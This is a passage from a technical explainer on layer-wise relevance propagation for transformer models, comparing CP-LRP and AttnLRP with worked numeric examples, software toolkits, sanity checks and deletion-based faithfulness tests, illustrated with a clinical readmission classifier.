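$$R(v_{jp})=\sum_i\frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip})$$

Here $v_{jp}$ is entry $p$ of token $j$'s value, $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ places on token $j$, and $o_{ip}$ is the output for token $i$. No relevance reaches the softmax, so it needs no rule. CP-LRP also treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale are linear steps, which the epsilon rule can handle.

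Arras and colleagues point out that CP-LRP treats attention the same way the older rule treats gates in recurrent networks. It conserves relevance, apart from what biases and the stabiliser absorb, but assigns none to queries and keys. If the word "denies" changes a prediction only by altering how strongly a head weights the symptoms that follow it, CP-LRP gives "denies" no credit for that effect. The word may still receive relevance through its own value.

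Published results for the 2022 method may not all use the same calculation. According to Arras and colleagues, the first implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, and not to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. They date the first implementation for a complete transformer to 2023.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well as the values. Achtibat and colleagues avoid the doubling by giving each factor of a product half of the relevance:

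$$R(v_{jp})=\sum_i\frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip}),\qquad R(a_{ij})=\sum_p\frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip})$$

They derive the equal split in two ways. A Taylor expansion of a product of two numbers at their actual values gives each factor a term equal to the whole product, and leaves a constant term equal to the negative of the product. Dividing this constant equally between the factors leaves each with half the product. The game-theoretic formula behind SHAP gives the same answer if zero stands for a missing factor. The product is then zero until both factors are present, so the formula credits them equally.

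For softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use a linear approximation at the actual scores and let the hidden bias keep its share. If $s_{ij}$ is the attention score that becomes the weight $a_{ij}$, the rule is

$$R(s_{ij})=s_{ij}\left(R(a_{ij})-a_{ij}\sum_m R(a_{im})\right)$$

A score of zero gets no relevance, so the explosion can't occur. The researchers argue that a bias belongs here because softmax returns $1/N$ even when every score is zero. The remaining relevance goes to the queries and keys, again half to each.

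For layer normalisation, AttnLRP uses the same rule as CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero, where each output depends on only one input. This derivation adds little support, because any rule that conserves relevance must assign all of an output's relevance to its only input. They expand softmax around the actual input but normalisation around zero, and keep the hidden bias in only one of the two cases. Sixt and Landgraf objected to this freedom in choosing reference points. Both choices have sensible practical reasons, but the theory alone doesn't determine them.

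AttnLRP's equal split also applies outside attention. The feed-forward blocks of LLaMA 2 multiply two computed vectors, one of which acts as a gate. Mixtral, another generative model, also has a softmax that weights the contributions of several feed-forward blocks. When Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to these models, they treated the gates and the softmax weights as constants.

### One attention step worked both ways

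For example, an attention head might read two tokens with attention scores of 2 and 0 and scalar values of 3 and 1. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is $0.88\times 3+0.12\times 1=2.76$. We set the output's relevance equal to its value.

CP-LRP assigns relevance of 2.64 and 0.12 to the two values. AttnLRP assigns them half as much, 1.32 and 0.06, and sends the other 1.38 to the attention weights, also as 1.32 and 0.06. The softmax rule then gives the first score a relevance of $2\times(1.32-0.88\times 1.38)=0.21$. The second score gets no relevance because it is zero.

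| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First value | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Second value | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Queries and keys | 0 | 0.21 |
| Hidden bias in softmax | 0 | 1.17 |
| Total | 2.76 | 2.76 |

The hidden bias absorbs 42% of the relevance in this step. The loss over a whole network depends on how much relevance passes through attention, and researchers have measured this loss on real models.

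The 0.21 greatly underestimates the attention score's effect. If the first score were 0 instead of 2, the head would weight the tokens equally and output 2, so the score added 0.76. The estimate gets worse as attention becomes more selective. With scores of 10 and 0, the head takes almost everything from the first token, and its output is close to 3. The scores have added about 1, but the softmax rule gives them less than 0.001, because a small change in either score would barely change the weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure when the scores are large but similar. Attention then looks evenly spread, although removing one input could change the output a lot.

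AttnLRP's softmax rule also depends on the size of the scores, although softmax depends only on their differences. Scores of 102 and 100 produce the same weights as 2 and 0 and the same total relevance of 0.21, but their individual relevances are about 10.7 and −10.5.

When the hidden bias absorbs nearly all the relevance sent to the attention weights, AttnLRP works much like CP-LRP with each attention block's contribution halved. Relevance that passes through the residual connections isn't halved, so AttnLRP assigns more relevance than CP-LRP to what a token's vector already contained and less to information added from other tokens.

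Both methods give the second token positive relevance, even though it lowers the output. Removing it would leave the head with only the first token and raise the output from 2.76 to 3. The second token lowers the output by competing for attention, which CP-LRP can't capture because it treats the attention weights as fixed. AttnLRP can capture this effect in principle, but it doesn't here because its softmax rule multiplies by the second token's score, which is zero.

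### Computing relevance with altered gradients

LRP software has usually replaced the backward step of every layer with a hand-written rule. A simpler approach is to rewrite a few steps of the model so that the outputs stay the same but the gradients change. Multiplying the altered gradients by the activations then gives the LRP relevances at any layer. Other researchers had already used this approach for CP-LRP, and Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP and gave proofs for it.

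The method relies on a standard instruction in the programming library PyTorch that makes the software treat a number as a constant when it computes gradients. The changes are as follows:

- For an activation function $g$, the program computes $z\cdot[g(z)/z]$ and holds the bracket constant. The gradient times the input is then the same before and after the function, so relevance passes through unchanged.
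- For layer normalisation, it holds the standard deviation constant.
- For CP-LRP, it holds the attention weights constant.
- For AttnLRP, it computes each product as $0.5\,ab+[0.5\,ab]$ and holds the bracket constant, which halves both gradients.
- AttnLRP's softmax needs no change, because its rule is already gradient times input.

In the worked example, the altered gradient for the first value is 0.44. Multiplying it by the value itself, 3, gives 1.32, as before. Linear layers need no change either. The program never divides by a unit's total, so it doesn't need the epsilon rule's stabiliser.

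Arras and colleagues released this approach as a toolbox called LRPx. They compared its speed with that of LXT, the original AttnLRP software, on the first 1,000 sentences of their grammar test. Depending on the graphics card, the median speed-up was 1.83 to 1.98 times for BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters.

The proofs also show that, in a transformer, CP-LRP and AttnLRP with the epsilon rule are both gradient times input with certain gradients switched off or halved. Their implementations differ by a few lines of code, so a hospital's data team can compute both explanations for the same note with little extra work.

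Achtibat and colleagues could not use FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, because their software needed access to the attention weights. They also ran Mixtral with its weights rounded to 4 bits and listed the effect of this rounding on the relevances as an open question. Arras and colleagues found that calculating with 16-bit instead of 64-bit numbers made almost no difference to their test results.

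### Relevance for a word's position

ClinicalBERT adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. An explanation that propagates relevance back only as far as this sum includes the position vector's share in the word's score. One that continues through the addition but reports only the word embedding's share omits some of the relevance.

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) treats each input as a pair of a token and its position. For learned position vectors, it uses the epsilon rule to divide relevance between the two. If an entry of the combined vector is 0.9, with 0.6 from the token and 0.3 from the position, a relevance of 0.3 splits into 0.2 for the token and 0.1 for the position.

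LLaMA and many other recent generative models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as one factor in a product and give it half of the relevance that reaches the query and the key. This works with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP, which assigns no relevance to queries and keys. Bakish and colleagues compute a token's final score by adding up only the positive relevances across the embedding and all the layers, so the score is no longer a share of the logit and can't show evidence against the prediction.

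On film reviews classified by LLaMA 2, the combined method scored 0.796 in a test that masks parts of the input, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.771 for position relevances alone. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier methods missed an important signal. That signal is hard to interpret because the method always assigns a rotation half of the relevance that the query and key received, and those vectors depend on the word as well as its position. A high position score for "sepsis" would therefore not show that the word's position in the note affected the model's output.

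### Rules for elementary operations

LXT needs a modified copy of every type of model it supports. In December 2025 these were Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. A clinical model with an unusual design would need new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes DynamicLRP to avoid this. When a model runs, PyTorch records every addition, multiplication and other elementary operation in a computation graph, which it later uses to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP attaches a relevance rule to each type of operation and follows the graph backwards, so it doesn't need separate code for each type of model.

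PyTorch's computation graph stores only what gradients require, which isn't always enough for LRP. The gradient of $a+b$ is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but an LRP rule needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation that stored its values. It recomputes $a$ and $b$ from there, then divides the relevance. Residual connections can make two of these searches wait for each other, and the algorithm breaks such deadlocks by running a search ahead of the normal order.

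DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. An operation counts as covered if the software has a rule for it, even if the rule is a poor one. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance by absolute size. If 5 and −4 are added to make 1, both then get a positive share of the relevance, whereas the epsilon rule gives the −4 a negative share. In a clinical note, dividing by absolute size could make evidence against a diagnosis look like evidence for it.

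The user must still choose how to handle attention. In a question-answering test, Lee and Millan Arias turned on the AttnLRP rules for Flan-T5 but not for RoBERTa. The highest-scoring token fell inside the correct answer 95.06% of the time for Flan-T5 and 93.70% for RoBERTa. In a test on a vision transformer, they skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP's own software (9.74 images a second compared with 6.02) but used more graphics memory (1.6 GB compared with 0.96 GB).

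| Software | How it works | Transformers supported |
|---|---|---|
| Zennit | Replaces the backward step of each module | Any, if the user supplies rules for attention |
| LXT | Modifies a copy of each model, building on Zennit | The models listed above |
| LRPx | Gradient times input with altered gradients | BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 in the published tests |
| DynamicLRP | Applies a rule to each operation in the computation graph | Any model built from operations it covers |

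### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of the chosen output token and carries it backwards through the network, transforming it at each layer until it matches the input embeddings. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the transformed vector. Like LRP, the method needs only one backward pass and also scores the model's internal units.

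At each attention head, the user sets how much of the vector goes through the value, query and key routes, using three weights that add up to 1. The defaults are one half for the value and one quarter each for the query and key. Another two weights divide the vector between the two factors of a gated feed-forward block, with a default of one half each.

These are the proportions used in AttnLRP, which gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights, then splits whatever passes through softmax equally between queries and keys. Jantsch and colleagues also take their softmax step from AttnLRP and treat normalisation and activation functions as it does. On a gated model such as Llama, their default setting is therefore AttnLRP written in a different form. Their comparison leaves out AttnLRP and CP-LRP, so their method's lead over the methods it does include is little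 evidence that the design improves on LRP.

Jantsch and colleagues' tests of other weights are more informative, because sending all relevance through the value route and the ungated factor reproduces CP-LRP. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews, and scored each setting by removing and restoring tokens. The default scored 38.26, the CP-LRP setting scored 27.44, and sending all relevance through the queries, keys and gates scored only 6.54. For ranking attention heads and neurons on a different task, the best settings put most of the weight on the queries, keys and gates, so a good rule for highlighting words may not be the best one for studying the model's internal parts.

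### Encoder classifiers and generative models

The evidence is divided for encoders such as ClinicalBERT. In the grammar test by Arras and colleagues, on the smaller version of BERT, the verb's subject was among the two most relevant tokens 77.5% of the time with AttnLRP and 68.8% with CP-LRP. Ranking tokens by the size of the plain gradient also reached 77.5%, so AttnLRP's extra rules brought no advantage over a much simpler method. In a comparison by You and colleagues on BERT sentiment classifiers, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out more closely than AttnLRP did. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones.

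These findings are compatible because the grammar test assumes that the model used the subject, while leave-one-out does not. For a readmission score, CP-LRP is better if clinicians will read the relevance values as shares of the logit, since it loses no relevance in softmax. AttnLRP is better if the developers suspect that some words matter mainly by directing attention to others, as negations might. ClinicalBERT lacks gated blocks, one of the features that give AttnLRP its largest gains. In Flan-T5, which also lacks them, switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP raised the share of questions where the top token lay in the correct answer only from about 90% to 94%.

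The case for AttnLRP is stronger in recent generative models. In Mixtral, the same measure was 50% with CP-LRP. It rose to 70% when Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP's rules for attention, to 78% when they added its rules for the gated blocks, and to 96% when they added its rule for the softmax that weights the feed-forward blocks. This measure assumes that the model relied on the answer's own words, but the results agree with the film-review scores from Llama 3.1. In the grammar test on the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, AttnLRP found the subject 88.4% of the time and CP-LRP 69.0%.

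GPT-2 is an exception. On its smallest version, CP-LRP found the subject 73.8% of the time and AttnLRP 70.5%. The best result, 86.7%, came from ALTI-Logit, a related method that treats attention weights as constants and does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward blocks. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. GPT-2's lack of gated blocks can't be the whole reason, because BERT also lacks them and AttnLRP did better on BERT. A team with a new clinical model should therefore compare both rules on that model rather than rely on results from another family of models.

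## Checking the calculation before trusting the highlighted words

An LRP program can have a serious mistake and still highlight sensible words. If it applies the wrong rule to one layer of a readmission model, "heart failure" may still get the highest relevance score, and nobody reading the note would notice the mistake. Developers can look for such mistakes without medical labels or a doctor's opinion. They can add up the relevance at each layer, compare the explanations of networks that compute the same function, and replace the model's weights with random numbers to see whether the highlights change.

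### Adding up relevance at each layer

To check conservation, the program divides the total relevance at each layer by the logit. A ratio of 1 means no relevance has been lost, and a sudden jump or drop between two layers shows where to look for a mistake.

The ratio is rarely exactly 1, because biases, the stabiliser and AttnLRP's softmax rule absorb relevance by design. Achtibat and colleagues regard relevance absorbed by a bias as "preserved, rather than lost". This suggests a stricter check, which is to record the relevance these terms absorb and add it to the total. The result should match the logit apart from rounding, so any larger gap is probably due to a bug.

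Enormous positive and negative relevances, such as those a poor softmax rule produces, can cancel and still give the correct total, so it's worth recording the largest relevance at each layer as well as the sum.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that is particularly easy to miss in LRP software for vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The software has to modify every normalisation layer to treat the standard deviation as a constant. In a popular library of image models, some normalisation layers have their own code, and software that modifies only the general class skips them. The relevances at a skipped layer then add up to zero, and the software reports no error. The HiLRP program now stops if it finds an unmodified layer. In ClinicalBERT, a single missed layer could bring the total relevance for the whole note to about zero.

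The highlights may look right even when the relevances don't add up to the logit. Nishankar and colleagues extended AttnLRP to five newer image models without writing rules for their unfamiliar layers. The pixel relevances added up to zero on four of the models and to 3.08 times the logit on the fifth. Yet the most relevant pixel lay inside the right object in 80% to 98% of the images, because the location of the largest value doesn't depend on the total.

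### Whether conservation is a virtue in itself

Nishankar and colleagues also compared the two ways of handling attention. AttnLRP retained only 0.29 of the relevance, while CP-LRP retained 0.82, but AttnLRP located objects better on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. In the main benchmark, AttnLRP's most relevant pixel lay inside the object in 78% of the images, compared with 70% for HiLRP, which uses the CP-LRP rule. On DeiT-B, a similar model, HiLRP did better, with 90% compared with 84% for AttnLRP. Each percentage comes from about 100 images, so chance could explain much of these differences.

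The researchers chose CP-LRP because they wanted scores that divide up the logit, which is a good reason if people will read the scores as shares. Suppose a readmission logit is 2.3 and AttnLRP retains 29% of it, so the word relevances add up to 0.67. A word with a relevance of 0.3 then has 45% of the words' total but only 13% of the logit. A display that rescales the word relevances to add up to 100% would hide this difference.

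The HiLRP paper's own results make it hard to treat conservation as a strict standard, though. HiLRP's pixel relevances added up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit on the five newer models, and on two of them the sum was below the 0.29 for which the paper criticizes AttnLRP. The paper attributes this to the gamma rule in the first layers and claims exact conservation only for tokens, not pixels.

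Neither conservation nor a test of whether the map finds the object measures faithfulness. A meaningless division of relevance can still conserve the total, and the object test assumes that the model used the object. Conservation is mainly useful for catching bugs and giving the numbers a unit. An unexplained loss of relevance needs investigating, but a known loss in softmax isn't enough reason to reject AttnLRP's ranking of the words.

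### Comparing equivalent networks

Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Leave-one-out meets this requirement because it uses only the model's outputs, and integrated gradients meets it because identical functions have identical gradients. LRP can violate it because it divides relevance using intermediate results, which depend on how the network does the calculation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan showed this in 2017 with two equivalent networks whose ReLUs were arranged differently.

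You et al. prove that AttnLRP's rule for products fails too. Their example multiplies the inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, which a program can compute as $(2\times3)\times4$ or as $2\times(3\times4)$. With the first grouping, the rule assigns a relevance of 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of the 2 and 3, which it splits equally between them. With the second grouping, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each.

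| Method | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, $(2\times3)\times4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, $2\times(3\times4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal split of the whole product | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both groupings conserve relevance, so adding up the totals would not reveal the problem. The third row follows from a rule by Achtibat et al. that divides a product's relevance equally among its factors, however many there are. Software that recognised the whole product as one operation could use that rule and avoid the inconsistency. You et al. suggest a similar remedy for transformers, treating a larger part of each attention block as a single step, but they have not tested it. Researchers already do something similar in image networks by merging batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer before running LRP.

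To see whether the problem appears in a trained network, You and colleagues removed the softmax from attention. What remains is a product of queries, keys and values, which a program can group in either of two ways:

$$(QK^\top)V=Q(K^\top V)$$

AttnLRP gives the values half of the relevance under the first grouping and a quarter under the second, while the queries' share rises. The researchers built a small network for each grouping, with the same weights in both, and the networks classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. Although the two networks compute the same function, their AttnLRP explanations had a correlation of 0.79. For integrated gradients and leave-one-out, the correlation was 1.

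The same experiment shows that invariance doesn't make an explanation accurate. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so it tended to rank pixels in the opposite order. AttnLRP's correlation was close to zero for both networks (0.07 and −0.07).

These networks were tiny and had no softmax. In ordinary transformers, a softmax between the two products prevents regrouping them, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations of ClinicalBERT would change in this way.

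The rules for linear layers can cause a similar problem. Suppose a network computes $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_1-x_2$, then adds them. The output is $2x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect. With inputs of 2 and 1, the epsilon rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 4 and $x_2$ a relevance of 0, whether or not the program merges the two layers. The gamma rule with $\gamma=1$ also gives them 4 and 0 if the layers are merged, but it gives them 3.33 and 0.67 if the layers are separate, so $x_2$ gets a sixth of the relevance even though it can't affect the output.

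#### Does this matter for a model whose computation is fixed?

A hospital runs one implementation of its model, so it could reasonably ask why a hypothetical equivalent implementation should matter. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the process that produced the output, so implementations that reach the same output by different processes might need different explanations.

Moving a pair of brackets can double an input's relevance from 6 to 12 without changing how the model weighs the evidence in a note, so a reader shouldn't take the difference between those numbers as a fact about the model's reasoning. This matters in practice when software is updated or models are compared. An update might rearrange a calculation without changing any predictions, and clinicians would then see different highlights for the same note and the same predicted risk. A hospital can guard against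 this by keeping a fixed set of notes and comparing their logits and word relevances before and after every update.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in 2018. The tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the last layer and working back toward the input, and recomputes the explanation at each stage. Since the model's output changes, the highlights should change too. If a readmission model with a random final layer still highlighted "sepsis" and "warfarin" in the same proportions, the highlights could not be showing how the trained model used those words.

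Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran this test on image networks and found that several versions of LRP failed. They traced the failure to the $z^+$ rule, which passes back only positive contributions. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Under fairly mild conditions, the product of many such matrices maps every starting vector to almost the same direction.

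A network with two units per layer illustrates the effect. Suppose that at every layer the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. If all the relevance starts in the first unit, three layers later it is split 58.3% to 41.7%. If it all starts in the second, the split is 55.6% to 44.4%, which is nearly the same. After enough steps, the last layers can change little more than the overall scale of the explanation, even though they determine what the model predicts.

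The researchers saw this happen in VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights. Their maps explaining the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical. They also inserted random relevances near the top of trained networks and propagated them down through the layers. For nearly every method they tested, the resulting relevances pointed in almost the same direction regardless of the starting values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The exceptions were the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each activation with its value on a reference input.

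#### Which rules the argument covers

The proof by Sixt and colleagues covers the $z^+$ rule and the other deep Taylor rules that produce only positive relevance. In their experiments, the finding also held for common settings of the alpha-beta rule, which weights positive and negative contributions separately. Using the basic rule in the last few layers and an alpha-beta rule below them didn't solve the problem.

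The basic rule avoids this problem because it also passes negative relevance back. The epsilon rule, the usual choice for language models, behaves almost identically when $\varepsilon$ is small, so the argument doesn't apply to it either. The test is worth running for the gamma rule with a large $\gamma$, which brings it close to the $z^+$ rule. All of these experiments used convolutional image networks, so they provide little evidence about how quickly the problem would develop in a transformer.

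#### Flaws in the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test is a poor way to rank methods. Most of them also worked on the original LRP paper, so they had an interest in defending the method, but their objections are specific and easy to check.

One objection is that noise helps a method pass the test. The test usually measures how similar two maps are, and lower similarity scores better, so a method that ignored the model and coloured words at random would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which helps gradient-based methods pass.

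Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers discard the information about a word, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful explanation should give that word little relevance both before and after randomisation. Units with strong activations also tend to remain influential. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more under random weights is at most about 3% by Binder and colleagues' formula.

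Residual connections preserve even more information, because they carry it around the randomised layer. In ResNet-34, an image network with such connections, randomising one layer left the 1,000 class logits clearly correlated with their original values. The LRP map hardly changed, which was the right result because the model's output had not changed much. The same could happen in ClinicalBERT, which also has residual connections.

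Keeping or discarding the signs of the scores can also change the test's result. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients failed when the test used absolute values but passed when it kept the signs. An LRP test should keep them as well, because a word's shift from supporting readmission to opposing it is a large change.

Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a pass-or-fail check of whether the weights affect the explanation at all. Their objections explain why a good explanation might change only slightly, but they don't account for the $z^+$ rule's nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog, which came from a trained network with none of its weights randomised. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a more sympathetic account, proposing that such maps represent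 the input information used in a decision, rather than a score for each input. Even if that is right, a hospital couldn't present the maps as shares of a readmission score.

For ClinicalBERT, a fair version of the test would randomise the final classifier first and then the layers below it, using several sets of random weights. It would compare the logits and the signed word relevances before and after randomisation, over many notes. The method fails if the logits change completely but the relevances barely change. If both change, the explanation depends on the weights, but it could still be a poor account of how the model used them.

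### What the impossibility theorems cover

A program can pass all these checks and still produce scores that can't be used to answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

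Suppose a model has one input, a laboratory value, and its risk score is 0 at a baseline value of 0 and 2 at the patient's value of 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be 2, whether the score is rising, falling or flat at the patient's value. A doctor therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a slightly lower value would reduce the predicted risk.

The theorem generalises this example. If the class of models is rich enough, as it is for most neural networks, then for any two kinds of behaviour near the patient's value, there are two models that each show one of them but receive the same attribution. A test that uses only the attribution therefore can't guarantee a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate, so it can't guarantee better results than guessing.

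Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three uses of attribution:

- deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better prediction
- finding out whether the model depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray
- predicting the effect of a very small change to the input, a task for which the plain gradient is reliable.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that trained models behave this badly. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables or images, but did not test any on text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

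#### Does LRP fall under them?

LRP doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. It divides up the whole logit rather than a difference from a baseline, and biases usually absorb part of that logit. The theorem also assumes that the attribution depends only on the function, the input and the baseline, but the multiplication example shows that LRP can give two different attributions for the same function.

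This defence is weak, because in the example with one laboratory value, a version of LRP that returned the biases' share to the input would also assign it 2 in every case. If the biases keep their share, the basic rule in a ReLU network equals gradient times input, which shows whether the score is rising or falling at that point. But the transformer rules switch off or halve some of the gradients, so even this becomes unreliable.

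*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a broader theorem, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly related. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. Clinical notes are full of related words, so one readmission model might rely on "sepsis" and a retrained version on the name of an antibiotic, with no difference in accuracy. A faithful explanation would have to change with the model, so a hospital shouldn't assume that LRP has failed when retraining changes the highlights.

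Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. This can take many runs when there is no particular suspicion to test. In their example, checking ten features of a reasonably smooth model for any effect, with a more than 90% chance of detecting a real one, takes roughly 20,000 runs. A narrow question takes far fewer. If LRP highlights a hospital's template heading, the data team can replace the heading in a few hundred notes and see whether the predicted risks change.

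## Testing explanations by removing words

Replacing a suspicious heading in a few hundred notes tests one explanation. Researchers test a whole attribution method similarly, by removing the words it ranks highest, running the model again and recording how far its output falls. If the model relied on those words, the output should fall quickly. Much of the evidence that LRP is faithful comes from this deletion test, and small choices in its design can change which method scores best.

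### The procedure

For a readmission model, the test runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the complete note and record the probability or logit for the prediction.
2. Rank the words by relevance, from the strongest support for the prediction down to the strongest evidence against it.
3. Remove the top word, or the top few per cent of the words, and record the new output.
4. Continue down the ranking, recording the output after each removal.
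5. Restore the note and repeat steps 3 and 4 from the bottom of the ranking upwards.
6. Restore the note again and remove words in several random orders.
7. Average the results over many notes.

If a ranking is faithful, removing the most relevant words first makes the model's output fall quickly, while removing the least relevant first keeps it high. The test also removes words in random orders for comparison, because removing almost any words can change the output. In a signed ranking, the least relevant words are those that counted against the prediction, so removing them first can raise the output above its starting value.

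A tester can remove a word by deleting it and closing the gap, replacing it with a mask token, stopping the other tokens from attending to it, setting its embedding to zero, or putting a word from another text in its place.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.90 probability of readmission. Removing the three most relevant words one after another lowers this to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. Removing the three least relevant words gives 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop from the starting value:

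$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[f(x)-f(x_{(k)})\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps and $x_{(k)}$ is the note after $k$ steps. Removing the most relevant words first gives drops of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, which average 0.47. Removing the least relevant words first gives drops of 0, 0.02 and 0.05, which average 0.02. The gap between the unrounded averages is 0.44. A larger gap means the ranking separates important words from unimportant ones more clearly.

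Two related measures, which the ERASER benchmark made standard in 2020, use a fixed set of top-ranked words $r$. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the tester removes the set, and *sufficiency* is the drop when the tester removes everything else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

In the example, the comprehensiveness of the top three words is 0.60. If the model predicted a probability of 0.82 from those three words alone, their sufficiency would be 0.08. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

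Papers use opposite sign conventions for these measures. Some report the drop in the output and others report the output that remains, often under the same name.

| Measure | Value in the example | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Mean drop, most relevant first | 0.47 | High |
| Mean output, most relevant first | 0.43 | Low |
| Mean drop, least relevant first | 0.02 | Low |
| Mean output, least relevant first | 0.88 | High |
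| Comprehensiveness | 0.60 | High |
| Sufficiency as a drop | 0.08 | Low |
| Sufficiency as the remaining output | 0.82 | High |

You et al. report the remaining output and call it AOPC, so a low score is good when they remove the most relevant words first. Jantsch et al. use "disruption" for the probability that remains after they remove the top words, so low disruption is good, although the name suggests the opposite. The gap is safer to compare because it is 0.44 under either convention, as long as the researchers subtract in the direction that makes a high value good.

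A deletion test uses only how the words rank by relevance. Relevances of 3, 2 and 1 get the same result as relevances of 300, 2 and 1, so a good score doesn't show that readers can treat the numbers as shares of the logit. The result also depends on how many words the tester removes. If the tester removes every word, half of the recorded outputs come from texts missing more than half of their words.

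### Correlation with leave-one-out

Another way to test LRP is to correlate its relevances with the leave-one-out scores. A correlation of 1 means that the relevances increase exactly linearly with the scores, 0 means that there is no linear relationship, and −1 means that the relevances decrease exactly linearly as the scores increase.

This test accounts for the sizes of the relevances, and the model only processes texts with one word missing. However, the test has the same weakness as leave-one-out when information is repeated.

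You et al. rescaled every set of scores to add up to 1 before correlating them. This doesn't affect the correlation when the original total is positive, but it reverses the correlation's sign when the total is negative, which can happen with methods that produce negative scores. A hospital testing LRP should leave the scores unscaled, since correlation doesn't require a common total.

### Results for LRP

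Achtibat and colleagues ran deletion tests on LLaMA 2 when they introduced AttnLRP in 2024. Higher scores are better. On IMDB film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, compared with 1.72 for CP-LRP and 1.23 for integrated gradients. When the model predicted the next word in Wikipedia text, the scores were 10.93, 7.85 and 4.05, in the same order. The scores can exceed 1 because they measure logits rather than probabilities. Logits vary in size between tasks, so the larger Wikipedia scores don't mean the explanations were better there.

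These results clearly favour AttnLRP, but they come from the team that designed it and from a model with gated blocks, which favour the method. The comparison by You and colleagues used BERT, which has no such blocks, so it is a closer match for ClinicalBERT.

You et al. fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of IMDB reviews and of SST, a set of much shorter texts taken from film reviews. They removed a token by blocking attention to it. The two middle columns below show the average remaining output, and the last column shows the gap.

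| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
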